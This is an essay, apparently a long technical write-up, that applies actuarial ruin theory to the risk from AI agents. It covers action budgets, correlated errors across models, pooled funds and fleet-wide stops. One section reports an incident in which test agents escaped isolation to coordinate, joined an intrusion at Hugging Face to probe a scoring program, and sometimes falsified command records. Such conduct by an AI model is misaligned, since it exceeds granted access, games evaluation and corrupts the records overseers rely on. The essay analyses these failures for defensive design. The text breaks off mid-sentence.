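A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to large losses. Suppose a deletion has a 2.5% chance of costing \$60,000, and the log entry costs nothing. The expected loss is \$1,500. The charge is about \$2,030 if $\gamma$ is 0.00001 per dollar, and about \$24,000 if it is 0.0001.

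This is the price Bühlmann derived from Lundberg's inequality, with $\gamma$ in place of $k$. An operator could therefore set $\gamma$ using its capital and the ruin probability it accepts, but neither of the May papers sets it this way. Like Bühlmann's price, the charge is infinite for losses with a Pareto tail.

### Seven classes of action

The runtime sorts actions into seven classes, each with its own safe default:

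| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | The action itself |
| Additive write | Add a row to a table | The action itself |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon within a fixed cap | The action itself |
| Modifying write | Change a row | Show the change without making it |
| Destructive | Delete a table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
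| External commitment | Email a customer | Pass it to a person |

An action's class depends on what the action does, not on the tool's name. An action that moves money and binds an outside party counts as an external commitment, because the operator can't cancel an obligation to someone else. The cap on small payments doesn't grow with the budget, so a rich operator can't have large refunds treated as small ones.

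Actions in the first three classes are their own safe defaults, so their charge is zero. This saves a lot of checking, but small losses can add up without being charged. For example, the online shop's \$40 refunds would fall below a \$50 cap, so 1,000 wrong refunds in a week would use none of the agent's budget.

### One deletion, from quote to commit

In one of the live tests in *Insuring Every Action*, an agent has to remove a database table that looks unused but is still needed. Deleting it causes a loss of \$1,350. With a budget of 6,500, the runtime handles the deletion in three steps:

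1. **Quote.** The runtime translates the proposal into a standard form, classifies it as destructive and looks up the safe default. It then calculates the reserve, which is the estimated charge plus a margin for estimation error. For this deletion, the reserve is about 6,359. Neither the database nor the budget has changed yet.
2. **Bind.** The reserve fits within the budget, so the runtime deducts it, which leaves 141. It issues a signed token that permits this one action in the current state of the database. Two agents that share a budget can't both spend the same money, because the runtime checks and deducts in a single operation.
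3. **Commit.** A separate program, which holds the database credentials, compares the token with the database as it is now. If nothing relevant has changed, it deletes the table. Otherwise, the runtime has to make a new quote or use the safe default.

With a budget of 500, the process would end at the second step with a log entry. The agent never has the credentials, so it cannot skip the check even if someone manipulates it with a malicious prompt. The design does not protect against an attacker who steals the credentials or finds another way to reach the database.

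The deletion costs \$1,350, so about 5,000 of the reserve is unused. The runtime records this unused amount but does not return it to the budget. A budget of 6,500 therefore allows only one such deletion, although it could cover the actual losses from four.

When a proposal is too garbled to classify, the runtime lists up to five plausible interpretations and uses the highest of their reserves. Treating such proposals as harmless would make an unreliable agent look safe.

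### Splitting an action into smaller ones

An agent might get around the charge by dividing a large action into small ones. Chen prevents this within an "underwriting boundary", a group of actions that share one running total. If the total exposure so far is $E$ and an action adds $\Delta E$, the charge is

$$\Phi(E+\Delta E)-\Phi(E),$$

where $\Phi$ is a function that the contract sets. When the charges for a series of actions are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel, and the sum is $\Phi(E_{\text{end}})-\Phi(E_{\text{start}})$. Ten small actions therefore cost the same as one large action with the same total exposure.

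A test in *Insuring Every Action* sets the reserve for a running total of $E$ dollars at $\Phi(E)=1.5\max(E-50,\,0)$. A single \$500 refund needs a reserve of 675. If the agent issues ten \$50 coupons instead, the first needs no reserve and each of the other nine needs 75, for the same total. An earlier version of the runtime priced each coupon separately, so it charged no reserve for any of them.

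Equal totals don't fully solve the problem. With a budget of 500, the runtime would reject the \$500 refund but permit seven coupons, worth \$350 in total, before the budget ran out. The revised version therefore checks the whole bundle before permitting any part of it, which works only if it can identify the bundle in advance.

The result also doesn't cover actions in different boundaries. In the coupon test, each boundary covers one merchant and one customer over a period of time, because the rule is designed to catch repeated refunds to the same customer. The shop's 1,000 wrong refunds would go to 1,000 different customers, so each running total would stay below \$50 and the reserve would still be zero, even if a single error caused all the refunds.

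A follow-up paper, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, June 2026), adds up exposure across all boundaries that the same operator controls. In one example, ten \$100 refunds in separate accounts incur no charge when assessed individually but \$500 when assessed together. At the same rate, the shop's wrong refunds would require a reserve of \$20,000, half of what they cost. The rule works only if the insurer can see which accounts belong to the same operator.

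The follow-up also considers operators who might save money by using a worse model. In one set of tests, Kimi K2.5 produced invalid commands about 36% of the time. If an operator pays for every valid risky action but nothing for invalid commands, it may prefer a model that often produces invalid ones, so Chen recommends a fee for each invalid command.

### The guarantee for a whole run

Let $L_s$ be the additional loss from step $s$, $\bar c_s$ the reserve for it, and $H_s$ everything that has happened before. The guarantee in *Insuring Every Action* starts from two conditions. Each reserve must be large enough with high probability, whatever the history,

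$$P(L_s\le\bar c_s\mid H_s)\ge 1-\alpha_s,$$

and the permitted chances of failure must add up to no more than $\alpha$ over the run.

Let $F_s$ be the event that the loss at step $s$ exceeds its reserve. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances, a fact known as the union bound. Therefore

$$P(F_1\text{ or }F_2\text{ or}\dots\text{ or }F_T)\le\sum_s P(F_s)\le\sum_s\alpha_s\le\alpha .$$

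If none of these events happens, total losses never exceed total reserves. The runtime never reserves more than the initial budget $B_0$, so losses stay within $B_0$ too. With $B_0$ as the capital and no income, this is a limit on the ruin probability:

$$\psi(B_0,T)\le\alpha .$$

The union bound holds whether or not the steps are independent. Suppose there are two steps, each with a 0.5% chance that the loss exceeds the reserve, so the bound is 1%. The chance of at least one failure is 0.5% if the steps always fail together, just under 1% if they are independent, and exactly 1% if they never fail together.

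This generality requires each reserve to be very cautious. The experiments divide $\alpha$ equally among the steps, so with an $\alpha$ of 5% and 100 steps, each reserve must be sufficient with a probability of 99.95%. The runtime can set the safety margin with conformal prediction, a method that ranks past estimation errors and uses one near the top. For 99.95%, the standard version needs at least 1,999 past cases to give a finite margin. An $\alpha$ of 0.5% over the same 100 steps would require at least 19,999.

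If a common cause is missing from those past cases, the condition on each step fails, although the union bound itself remains valid. If the data come only from weeks in which the agent understood the refund rule, the reserves may be far too small in a week when it does not. Suppose the condition holds unless a hidden fault occurs, and the fault has probability $q$ during the run. The ruin probability can then be as high as about $\alpha+q$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5% and a 5% chance of a fault, the limit is about 5.5%. If the fault was there from the start but never showed up in the data, there is no useful limit.

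The agent can also invalidate the calibration by adapting its policy to the reserves. Chen points out that ordinary conformal prediction generally loses its guarantee in this case, because the agent's new actions no longer resemble those used for calibration. *Insuring Every Action* leaves testing the per-step condition on fresh data to future work, so its experiments do not show whether the guarantee holds in practice.

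The budget theorem in Chen's theory paper is weaker, because it limits the sum of the charges rather than the losses. The deletion with a 2.5% chance of a \$60,000 loss has a charge of about \$2,030, so a \$50,000 budget allows 24 such deletions. The shop could stay within this budget and still have a ruin probability of 46%, which is the chance that at least one of the 24 deletions causes a loss if they are independent. To cover the loss with a probability of 99.95%, the reserve would have to be the full \$60,000, which exceeds the budget, so the runtime would refuse even the first deletion. An operator should therefore check that the reserves cover possible losses and not just the estimated charges.

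### Replayed database work

*Insuring Every Action* measures the share of risky actions that the runtime permits at each budget, and calls this the Authority Frontier. Some tests weight the actions by class and size. "Capital@50" is the smallest budget at which the share reaches 50%.

The largest test used three models, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each worked on four database tasks 30 times without restrictions, which gave 360 recorded runs. The runtime then processed the same proposals at different budgets:

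| Budget | Average loss | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$0 | 0% |
| 5,250 | \$0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | \$153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | \$227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | \$947 | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | \$948 | 53.3% |

Replaying the same proposals removes random differences between runs, so the changes come from the budget alone. But a real agent might respond to a refusal by trying something else, which a replay can't capture.

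At budgets up to 5,500, the runtime allowed no risky actions, so losses were zero only because the agents could not change or delete anything. The useful range is between about 5,750 and 6,250, where the agents could make some changes but no irreversible deletions. Just above that range, most of the protection disappeared.

*Insuring Every Action* gives conflicting figures for Capital@50 in this test. One passage puts it above 8,000, the highest budget tested, but also reports that the runtime permitted 55% at that budget, so the share must have reached 50% at or below 8,000. The abstract and the summary table give 6,457, which is probably correct because it fits the sudden change between 6,250 and 6,500.

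The claim that losses at high budgets match those without restrictions is also wrong. Without restrictions, the three models' average losses were \$987.50, \$1,012.50 and \$1,225.80, or about \$1,075 overall, since each model had the same number of runs. At a budget of 6,500, the average loss was \$947, with a 95% confidence interval of \$894 to \$996. At 8,000, the runtime still prevented about 12% of the loss, but it refused 45% of the risky actions to do so. A good filter would refuse a small share of actions and prevent a large share of the loss.

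### Refunds, shopping and flights

The refund simulation has five customer-service cases. Its losses include the cost of wrongly refusing a customer, so an agent can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

| Rule | Share of authority permitted | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 100% | \$302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | \$287 |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | \$13 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | \$52 |
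| Budget of 700 | 77% | \$147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | \$302 |

The runtime's best result came with a budget of 700, when it permitted slightly more than the fixed cap did, at about half the loss. The evidence is limited because there were only five cases and the researcher chose the costs. The lowest budgets still had the lowest loss, so the penalty for refusing customers was too small to outweigh the losses a very cautious agent avoided.

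The runtime also processed 60 published runs of GPT-4o on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with half the runs from an online shop and half from an airline. In the shop runs, the runtime permitted 21 of 43 risky actions with a budget of 250, and all 43 with a budget of 1,500. In the airline runs, it permitted 12 of 48 with a budget of 500. The "loss" in these tests is calculated from the reserves of the permitted actions, so it measures how much the agent was allowed to do rather than how much harm it did. The tests show that the runtime can process another system's records, but they don't show that it makes agents safer.

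| Test | Capital@50 | Average reserve needed to permit everything | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 6,457 | 9,602 | 0.67 |
| Airline | 1,014 | 1,032 | 0.98 |
| Online shop | 576 | 400 | 1.44 |
| Refund simulation | 289 | 520 | 0.56 |

The 22-fold range in Capital@50 comes mostly from differences in the size of the reserves in each test. Dividing each figure by the reserve needed to permit everything reduces the range to 2.6-fold, and the database no longer has the highest value. An operator therefore cannot choose a suitable budget from these figures without first checking how the reserves were set.

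### Three live models

In the live tests, the same three models worked on a real database through the runtime. One task was the table deletion described above. The other was to clean up old rows, where a mistake cost \$700. Each model ran each task five times under each of five combinations of rules and budgets, for 150 runs in total.

With a budget of 500, the runtime prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs that used the standard safe defaults. This was certain in advance, because the two harmful actions each needed a reserve of about 5,750 or more. A rule banning both actions would have done equally well. In one of the 30 runs, the connection to the model also failed.

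With a budget of 6,500, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini deleted the table in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five, for an average loss of \$540. It did not propose the deletion in the other three, so the difference came from the model, not the runtime. The runtime reserved enough to cover the loss but could not detect that the deletion was a mistake.

The agents often kept trying after a refusal. They proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 further risky actions on average, and the most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other. When the runtime sent refused deletions to a person, each run on the table task produced about two or three requests. An operator with hundreds of agents would have to budget for answering them.

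### The interface as ruin theory

The budget is never replenished, so the agent eventually can no longer take any risky action, even if it has never caused a loss. This makes the limit easy to enforce but restrictive for a useful agent.

The experiments report average losses and permitted actions but never estimate a ruin probability. At the level used in the tests, the guarantee limits this probability to at most 5% if the reserves are as reliable as the theory requires. Testing that limit would require simulating losses that sometimes exceed their reserves and counting how often the total loss exceeds the budget.

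An operator could also get a ruin limit directly from the entropic charges, by holding more capital than it lets the agent spend on charges. Let $u$ be the capital and $B$ the limit on total charges. Calculate each charge from the loss at that step, given the history, and consider the score

$$e^{\gamma(\text{losses so far}\,-\,\text{charges so far})}.$$

The score starts at 1, and each charge is exactly large enough to stop it from rising on average. At ruin, losses exceed $u$ while charges are at most $B$, so the score is above $e^{\gamma(u-B)}$. By the same argument as for Lundberg's inequality,

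$$\psi(u,T)\le e^{-\gamma(u-B)} .$$

With \$50,000 of capital, \$25,000 for charges and a ruin limit of 0.5%, $\gamma$ must be about 0.00021 per dollar. The deletion with a 2.5% chance of a \$60,000 loss would then be charged about \$42,600, so the runtime would refuse it. If a backup reduced the possible loss to \$6,000, the charge would be about \$293, and the agent could make 85 such deletions. This limit also holds without independent losses, but only if the probabilities are correct at every step.

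The June paper adds a premium that the operator pays to an insurer. Chen assumes without proof that the expected charges cover the insurer's expected costs. In ruin theory, this means assuming that the loading is not negative. An insurer could check the assumption only with data on real losses.

### Paying users after a failure

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which compensates users after an agent fails. The user first puts the agent's fee in escrow, which releases the money only if the work passes an agreed check. Escrow is enough for a job such as making slides, where the user can lose only the fee.

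For some jobs, an agent needs access to the user's money before anyone can check the result. The user can buy cover for these jobs from an underwriter, who charges a premium and may require collateral from the agent's provider. In one example, an agent exchanges \$10 for Canadian dollars, with a premium of \$0.20 and collateral of \$1. If the agent loses the \$10 and the contract covers the full amount, \$1 comes from the collateral and \$9 from the underwriter. The underwriter breaks even if this happens in about 2.2% of jobs. A user who declines the cover can still go ahead after accepting the risk in writing.

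Here the underwriter collects premiums, so its balance is an ordinary surplus process. Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 independent jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With a loading of zero, 44.6% of users chose cover, users' losses fell by 61%, and the underwriter ended with a deficit of 1,412. With a loading of 0.1, it ended with a surplus of 3,419. With a loading of 1, only 12.6% of users chose cover, and users' losses fell by only 24%.

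The reduction in losses looks better than it is because it does not count the premiums that users paid. The deficit is weak evidence that a loading of zero is too low. The simulated underwriter knew every job's true risk, so its expected profit was exactly zero, and a single run could have ended in either a surplus or a deficit. Ruin theory gives a better reason for a positive loading, since ruin is certain in the long run without one. The simulation also reports only the final balance, so an earlier ruin could go unreported.

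The standard prevents some failures because certain providers refuse to post collateral and their jobs are then cancelled. In simulations with different loadings, these cancellations reduced failures by 12% to 23%. Unlike Chen's runtime, the standard is not designed to block every action that the budget cannot cover.

Both systems depend on someone's estimate of the risk. Hua and colleagues also simulated an underwriter that mistook every risky job for a safe one. Its premiums fell to zero, 82% of users chose the cover, and the underwriter ended with a deficit of 67,483.

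## Many agents with one hidden cause of failure

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and are approximate because METR, which evaluates AI systems, used AI agents to help read more than a thousand transcripts.

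The agents' decisions were far from independent. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, most of the activity came from one internal model and roughly 5% from another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, and they shared a mistaken belief about how an automated program would score their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that scoring program. Agents then spread the idea through their messages. Of 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for at least four hours, over 90% soon joined the attack.

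Only a few percent of all the agents in the test took part, but this average is a poor measure of the risk from a group that can communicate. The 90% figure reflects more than contagion, because most of these agents were already looking for ways to cheat.

### How often different models make the same mistake

An operator might hope to avoid such failures by using several models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the models really are. They took the answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and checked how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

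| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

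In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the models' errors are equally large, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, rather than the 67% expected if the errors were independent.

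These tests don't directly measure how often two agents would cause the same loss. Kim and colleagues' agreement rate counts only questions that both models got wrong, so an operator also needs to know how often one model is wrong when the other is. Suppose a second model reviews an agent's decisions, errs on 40% of the cases where the agent errs, and makes the same mistake in 60% of those. It would approve 24% of the agent's mistakes. A reviewer that erred independently in 10% of cases, choosing at random among three wrong answers each time, would approve about 3%. The correlated reviewer is still useful, but an operator who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about seven.

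Shared judgements can also concentrate harm on particular people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of job applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of the agreement between models is legitimate because some applicants are a poor fit for the job, but an applicant the models misjudge may have nowhere else to apply.

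### A hidden condition in the ruin formula

Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel (2011), in *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks*, use a simple idea, called mixing, to calculate ruin probabilities when claims depend on each other. They suppose that the claims share a hidden condition and are independent once that condition is known. The ruin probability is then an average over the possible conditions:

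$$\psi(u)=\sum_i p_i\,\psi_i(u),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of condition $i$ and $\psi_i(u)$ is the ordinary ruin probability under it.

In the earlier example with exponential claims, one claim of average size 1 arrives per unit of time, and income is 1.25. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that doubles the claim rate from the start. Expected losses are then 2 per unit of time, which exceeds income, so ruin is certain sooner or later. The overall ruin probability is

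$$\psi(u)=0.99\times0.8\,e^{-0.2u}+0.01 .$$

More capital shrinks the first term but not the second. The ruin probability therefore never falls below 1%, and no amount of capital can meet a 0.5% limit over an unlimited horizon.

*Ruin Under Stochastic Dependence Between Premium and Claim Arrivals* (Vidmar, 2016) proves a more general version, in which the claim rate can take any value and income can also be random. The minimum ruin probability is the probability that expected claims are at least as large as expected income. Random income matters for agents because the same flaw may make an agent both more harmful and less productive. In the example, a flaw that raised the claim rate by 20% would leave income slightly above expected losses, so enough capital could still make ruin unlikely. If the flaw also cut income by 5%, ruin would be certain.

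A hidden condition can affect the size of claims instead of their number. In a talk about the 2011 paper, Constantinescu (2011) shows that exponential claims become Pareto claims if their rate parameter $\Theta$, the inverse of their average size, follows a gamma distribution. With suitable parameters, this gives exactly the Pareto distribution from the earlier example, in which the chance of a claim above $x$ is $(1+x)^{-2}$. If every claim has its own $\Theta$, the claims are independent, and a capital of about 845 keeps the ruin probability at 0.5%. If all claims share one $\Theta$, ruin is certain whenever $\Theta$ is 0.8 or less, because the average claim is then at least 1.25. The chance of this is

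$$1-1.8\,e^{-0.8}\approx 19\%.$$

A single claim has the same distribution in both cases, so an operator could not tell whether 845 was enough by looking only at the sizes of claims from many unrelated agents.

### Which limits respond to the hidden condition

Capital can still help over a finite horizon. The next table uses the exponential example over 100 time units. It applies equally to a fleet of 100 agents that work for one time unit, each with an average of one claim and an income of 1.25. In the middle column, each agent has an independent 1% chance of the flaw. In the last column, either all the agents have it or none do.

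| | No flaw | Separate flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected net loss | −25 | −24 | −24 |
| VaR at 95% | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| CVaR at 95% | 5.8 | 7.1 | 20.8 |
| VaR at 99.5% | 14.2 | 15.5 | 74.5 |
| Capital for a 0.5% ruin probability | About 24 | About 25 | About 76 |

A limit on expected cost can't distinguish between separate flaws and a shared one, because the average is the same. The 95% VaR hardly changes either, because the shared flaw occurs in only 1% of cases. The 95% CVaR rises sharply, because those cases make up a fifth of the worst 5% and have an average net loss of 75.

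The shared flaw roughly triples the capital needed to keep the ruin probability at 0.5%. With capital of 24, which would be enough without the flaw, the true ruin probability is about 1.5%. But the required capital rises sharply only if the flaw is more likely than the ruin limit. If the chance of the flaw were 0.4%, the required capital would rise only from 24 to about 31, although the flaw would still cause an average net loss of 75. Third parties would bear most of the difference between that loss and the capital. The CVaR at 95% would reflect the flaw more clearly, because it would double to about 11.9.

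None of these measures changes if the operator's model leaves out the flaw. The calculation then produces the first column, whatever the truth.

### Claims that cause more claims

Losses can also cluster without a hidden flaw, if one agent's mistake leads other agents to make mistakes. For example, one agent might write a false refund rule into a shared document that other agents then follow. *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims* (Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath, 2026) models this kind of contagion with a Hawkes process, in which every claim makes further claims more likely for a while.

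The claim rate has a normal level $b$. Each claim raises the current rate by $\eta$, and the increase then fades at rate $a$. A claim therefore causes $\eta/a$ further claims on average, each of which can cause more. If $\eta/a$ is below 1, the long-run claim rate is

$$\frac{b}{1-\eta/a}.$$

If $\eta/a$ is 1 or more, the claims keep multiplying and ruin is certain. Ruin can also be certain at much lower values. With a normal claim rate of 1, an average claim of 1 and an income of 1.25, expected losses equal income when $\eta/a$ is 0.2. At that value, every five claims cause one more on average, and these extra claims offset the whole loading.

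Weaker contagion also raises the capital needed. If every ten claims cause one further claim on average, the adjustment coefficient falls from 0.2 to about 0.1. Keeping the Lundberg bound on ruin probability at 0.5% then takes capital of about 53, twice as much as before, although expected losses rise by only 11%.

The Hugging Face attack involved both a common cause and contagion. The agents shared a mistaken belief from the start, and their messages made each new discovery available to hundreds of others. An operator can reduce contagion by limiting what agents can write to each other, which lowers $\eta$, or by correcting errors faster, which raises $a$, but neither would remove a flaw that every agent already has.

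Aubert and colleagues' model suggests that owners' financial support is least reliable when losses cluster. In the model, shareholders cover a deficit only if the company's future profits are worth more than the cost of covering it. A recent series of claims makes further claims more likely, which lowers the value of those profits, so the shareholders may let the company fail. An operator should therefore be cautious about counting a parent company's informal support as capital.

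### A shared guarantee fund

Several operators could instead pool part of their capital. *Multivariate Ruin in Lévy-Driven Insurance Risk Models Under Heavy Tails* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2026) analyses such a guarantee fund. Each company keeps some capital of its own, the fund pays any deficits beyond that, and ruin occurs when those deficits together exceed the fund.

Suppose that ten operators have capital of 100 each. Over the period they consider, each expects one claim, with the Pareto distribution used earlier. Without a fund, a claim above 100 ruins an operator, and the chance of at least one such claim is about 0.1%. If every operator instead pays half its capital into a fund, the fund holds 500. A single claim then has to exceed 550 to exhaust it, and the chance of that is about 0.003%. (These estimates ignore income and combinations of smaller claims.)

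The fund makes an unpaid loss about thirty times less likely. But Das and Fasen-Hartmann show that with heavy-tailed claims, one company's loss can still exhaust the fund. The fund's ruin probability therefore falls slowly as capital increases, at the same rate as without pooling. Doubling everyone's capital makes an unpaid loss only about four times less likely, with or without the fund.

A common cause of failure can cancel the fund's benefit. If the same flaw costs all ten operators 110 at once, each needs 60 from the fund. The total of 600 exceeds the 500 available, so the fund fails at a loss that would also have ruined each operator separately. A 0.1% chance of such a flaw would raise the overall probability of an unpaid loss to about what it was without the fund.

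The effect of even moderate correlation grows with capital. Das and Fasen-Hartmann simulated an insurer with three lines of business and equal capital for each line, and estimated the probability that at least two lines were in deficit at the same time. With independent lines, this probability falls roughly like $u^{-3}$, where $u$ is the total capital. If claims hit all three lines together and have a correlation parameter of 0.5, it falls roughly like $u^{-2}$. With a loading of 10%, the independent lines needed capital of about 160 to keep the probability at one in 10,000. The correlated lines needed about 370, based on interpolation between the simulated results, although they had fewer than half as many claims.

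### Insurers and losses from agents

An operator can pass part of the risk to an insurer, but a shared cause of failure can affect many of the insurer's customers at once. Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, not adding exclusions. QBE's head of cyber, for example, calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", and the company still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

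Many agent losses don't look like conventional cyber incidents. Most cyber contracts are written for specific security events, such as a hacker's attack or an employee's unauthorised access, but an agent that deletes a database may be using access its operator deliberately gave it. Some insurers may therefore decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. Specialist contracts from companies such as Armilla AI and Munich Re cover some other AI failures, including false outputs and poor performance.

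Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for events in which one model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Such an exclusion would remove an operator's cover when a common cause made losses largest. The policy would also seem more protective than it was, because the insurer would still pay ordinary claims and the gap would appear only after a widespread failure.

The insurer's caution is understandable, because a single catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars could cost more than cyber insurers collect in a year. Munich Re estimates that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly \$15 billion in 2025. An insurer could instead set an accumulation limit on losses from one model's failure, like the limits insurers set on losses from a single hurricane after Hurricane Andrew. If it had \$100 million of capital and set the limit at 20% of that, it could lose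 at most \$20 million from one model's failure. If each contract paid up to \$1 million and the failure might affect one customer in ten, the insurer could cover 200 customers of that model. If the failure might affect all of them, it could cover only 20.

The insurer has little evidence for choosing between one in ten and all of them, because there is little claims data on AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to develop the AI insurance market. Wider cover would help operators, but it would concentrate more losses in the same insurers unless they tracked which models their customers used.

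### More models, fewer simultaneous actions and a way to stop

Using several models can reduce the damage from one flaw, but it also creates more chances for a flaw to exist. Suppose that a fleet divides its work equally between its models, and that each model has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that doubles the claims from its agents. The other numbers are the same as before:

| Number of models | Lowest possible chance of eventual ruin | Capital for a 0.5% ruin probability over 100 time units |
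|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | About 76 |
| 2 | 2% | About 40 |
| 5 | 0.1% | About 27 |

With two models, a flaw in either raises the fleet's total claim rate to 1.5, which is still above its income of 1.25. Eventual ruin is therefore twice as likely as with one model, however much capital the operator has. But over 100 time units, the second model cuts the required capital by almost half, because losses build up more slowly. With five models, one flaw raises the claim rate only to 1.2, so the fleet can survive it with enough capital.

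The benefit of using different models depends on their flaws being independent, which the evidence on shared mistakes makes doubtful. If there were also a 0.5% chance of a flaw common to all five models, the chance of eventual ruin would be at least 0.5%. Diversity may also require using worse models, as it did in the Colombian law test.

How an operator divides work among models affects how much damage one failure can do. Das and Fasen-Hartmann give an example with three sources of claims and five separately funded portfolios. Three of the portfolios depend on one source each, and the other two depend on two sources each. One large loss can then ruin up to three portfolios, while ruining all five takes three large losses. If the sources are models and the portfolios are shops, a shop that uses one model for refunds and another for its database is exposed to flaws in both. Using two models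 protects the shop only if it can survive the failure of either one, or if one model can catch the other's mistakes.

A cap on simultaneous actions limits losses even if every model has the same flaw. Suppose 200 agents each have to make a database edit that would cost \$6,000 if it went wrong. If they all act at once, a shared mistake costs \$1.2 million. If only five may act at a time, and someone checks their results before the next five begin, the loss is at most \$30,000. With ten minutes for each group, the work takes nearly seven hours instead of ten minutes. The cap is much less useful for mistakes that nobody can detect for weeks, because it only delays those losses.

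A fleet-wide stop can be even more valuable if claims are visible quickly. In the example with one shared flaw, suppose the operator counts the claims after 20 time units and stops all agents if there are at least 30. The expected count is 20 without the flaw and 40 with it. The rule stops the fleet about 96% of the time when the flaw is present, with a false alarm rate of about 2% when it is absent. With capital of 24, this check reduces the ruin probability from about 1.5% to 0.7%. To reach 0.5%, the operator needs capital of about 26 instead of 76.

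A false alarm costs the operator an expected profit of 20 over the remaining 80 time units. Averaged across all runs, false alarms cost only about 0.4, so the rule is cheap in this example. It would help much less with a flaw that caused one enormous loss at many companies in the same minute, because there would be no early claims to count. If a flaw could appear at any time, the operator would have to check repeatedly, which would cause more false alarms.

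The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence about stopping a fleet, though not from a deliberate test. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, ended at the same time for reasons METR could not determine. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, but some agents may have abandoned the attack anyway because it had produced little useful information about the scoring program.

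Earlier in the incident, newly launched agents found the existing messages and quickly joined in. An operator that stops a fleet should therefore remove whatever the agents have left for each other before starting new agents. The operator also needs records that the agents can't alter. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents made the record show a false result for a command. These were small tests, but a stop rule that relied on such a record could miss the losses it was supposed to count.

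## Ruin probability when the model itself is wrong

The operator of the fleet with one shared flaw could calculate the right capital only after adding the flaw to the model. Another approach starts with an ordinary baseline model and finds the largest ruin probability among all models close to it. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) shows how to calculate this worst case. The user has to choose one number, $\delta$, the maximum distance allowed between a model and the baseline.

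### Transport cost

The distance between two models is the least movement of probability that turns one into the other, measured as the probability moved times the change in the loss. Suppose the baseline gives the online shop a 99% chance of losing nothing in a month and a 1% chance of losing \$60,000. In a second model, the chance of the loss is 2%. Getting from the baseline to this model requires moving 1% of the probability from \$0 to \$60,000, so the distance is $0.01\times60{,}000=\$600$. In a third model, the chance is still 1% but the loss is \$70,000. This requires moving 1% of the probability by \$10,000, so the distance is \$100. If $\delta$ is \$200, the models considered for the worst case include the third but not the second.

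In general, let $X$ follow the baseline $P_0$ and $Y$ follow the other model $P$. There are many ways to pair their outcomes, known as couplings, and the transport cost is the average distance under the best one:

$$d(P_0,P)=\min_{\text{couplings}}E\big[\text{distance}(X,Y)\big].$$

For a surplus process, $X$ and $Y$ are whole paths. The distance between two paths is roughly the largest difference between them at any time.

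### The enlarged ruin set

Suppose that the shop has \$50,000 of capital, that a surplus of exactly zero counts as ruin, and that the baseline for a year is as follows:

| Largest net loss during the year | Probability | Distance from ruin |
|---|---|---|
| \$0 | 90% | \$50,000 |
| \$40,000 | 9% | \$10,000 |
| \$60,000 | 1% | \$0 |

The baseline ruin probability is 1%. For a given $\delta$, making the near misses slightly worse raises it the most. Moving one percentage point of probability from a loss of \$40,000 to one of \$50,000 uses \$100 of $\delta$, so the worst-case ruin probability is 4% when $\delta$ is \$300. When $\delta$ is \$900, all the near misses become ruins and the worst case is 10%.

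This 10% is also the baseline probability of losing at least \$40,000. Blanchet and Murthy prove that, in general, the worst-case ruin probability equals the baseline probability of an enlarged ruin set, which contains every path that comes within some distance $r$ of ruin. At the right $r$, moving all those paths to ruin uses up exactly $\delta$. If no such $r$ exists, as with the \$300, the worst case includes only some of the paths at the edge of the set.

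There are infinitely many models within $\delta$ of the baseline, but the calculation never has to search through them. If $G$ is a baseline path's distance from ruin, the worst case is

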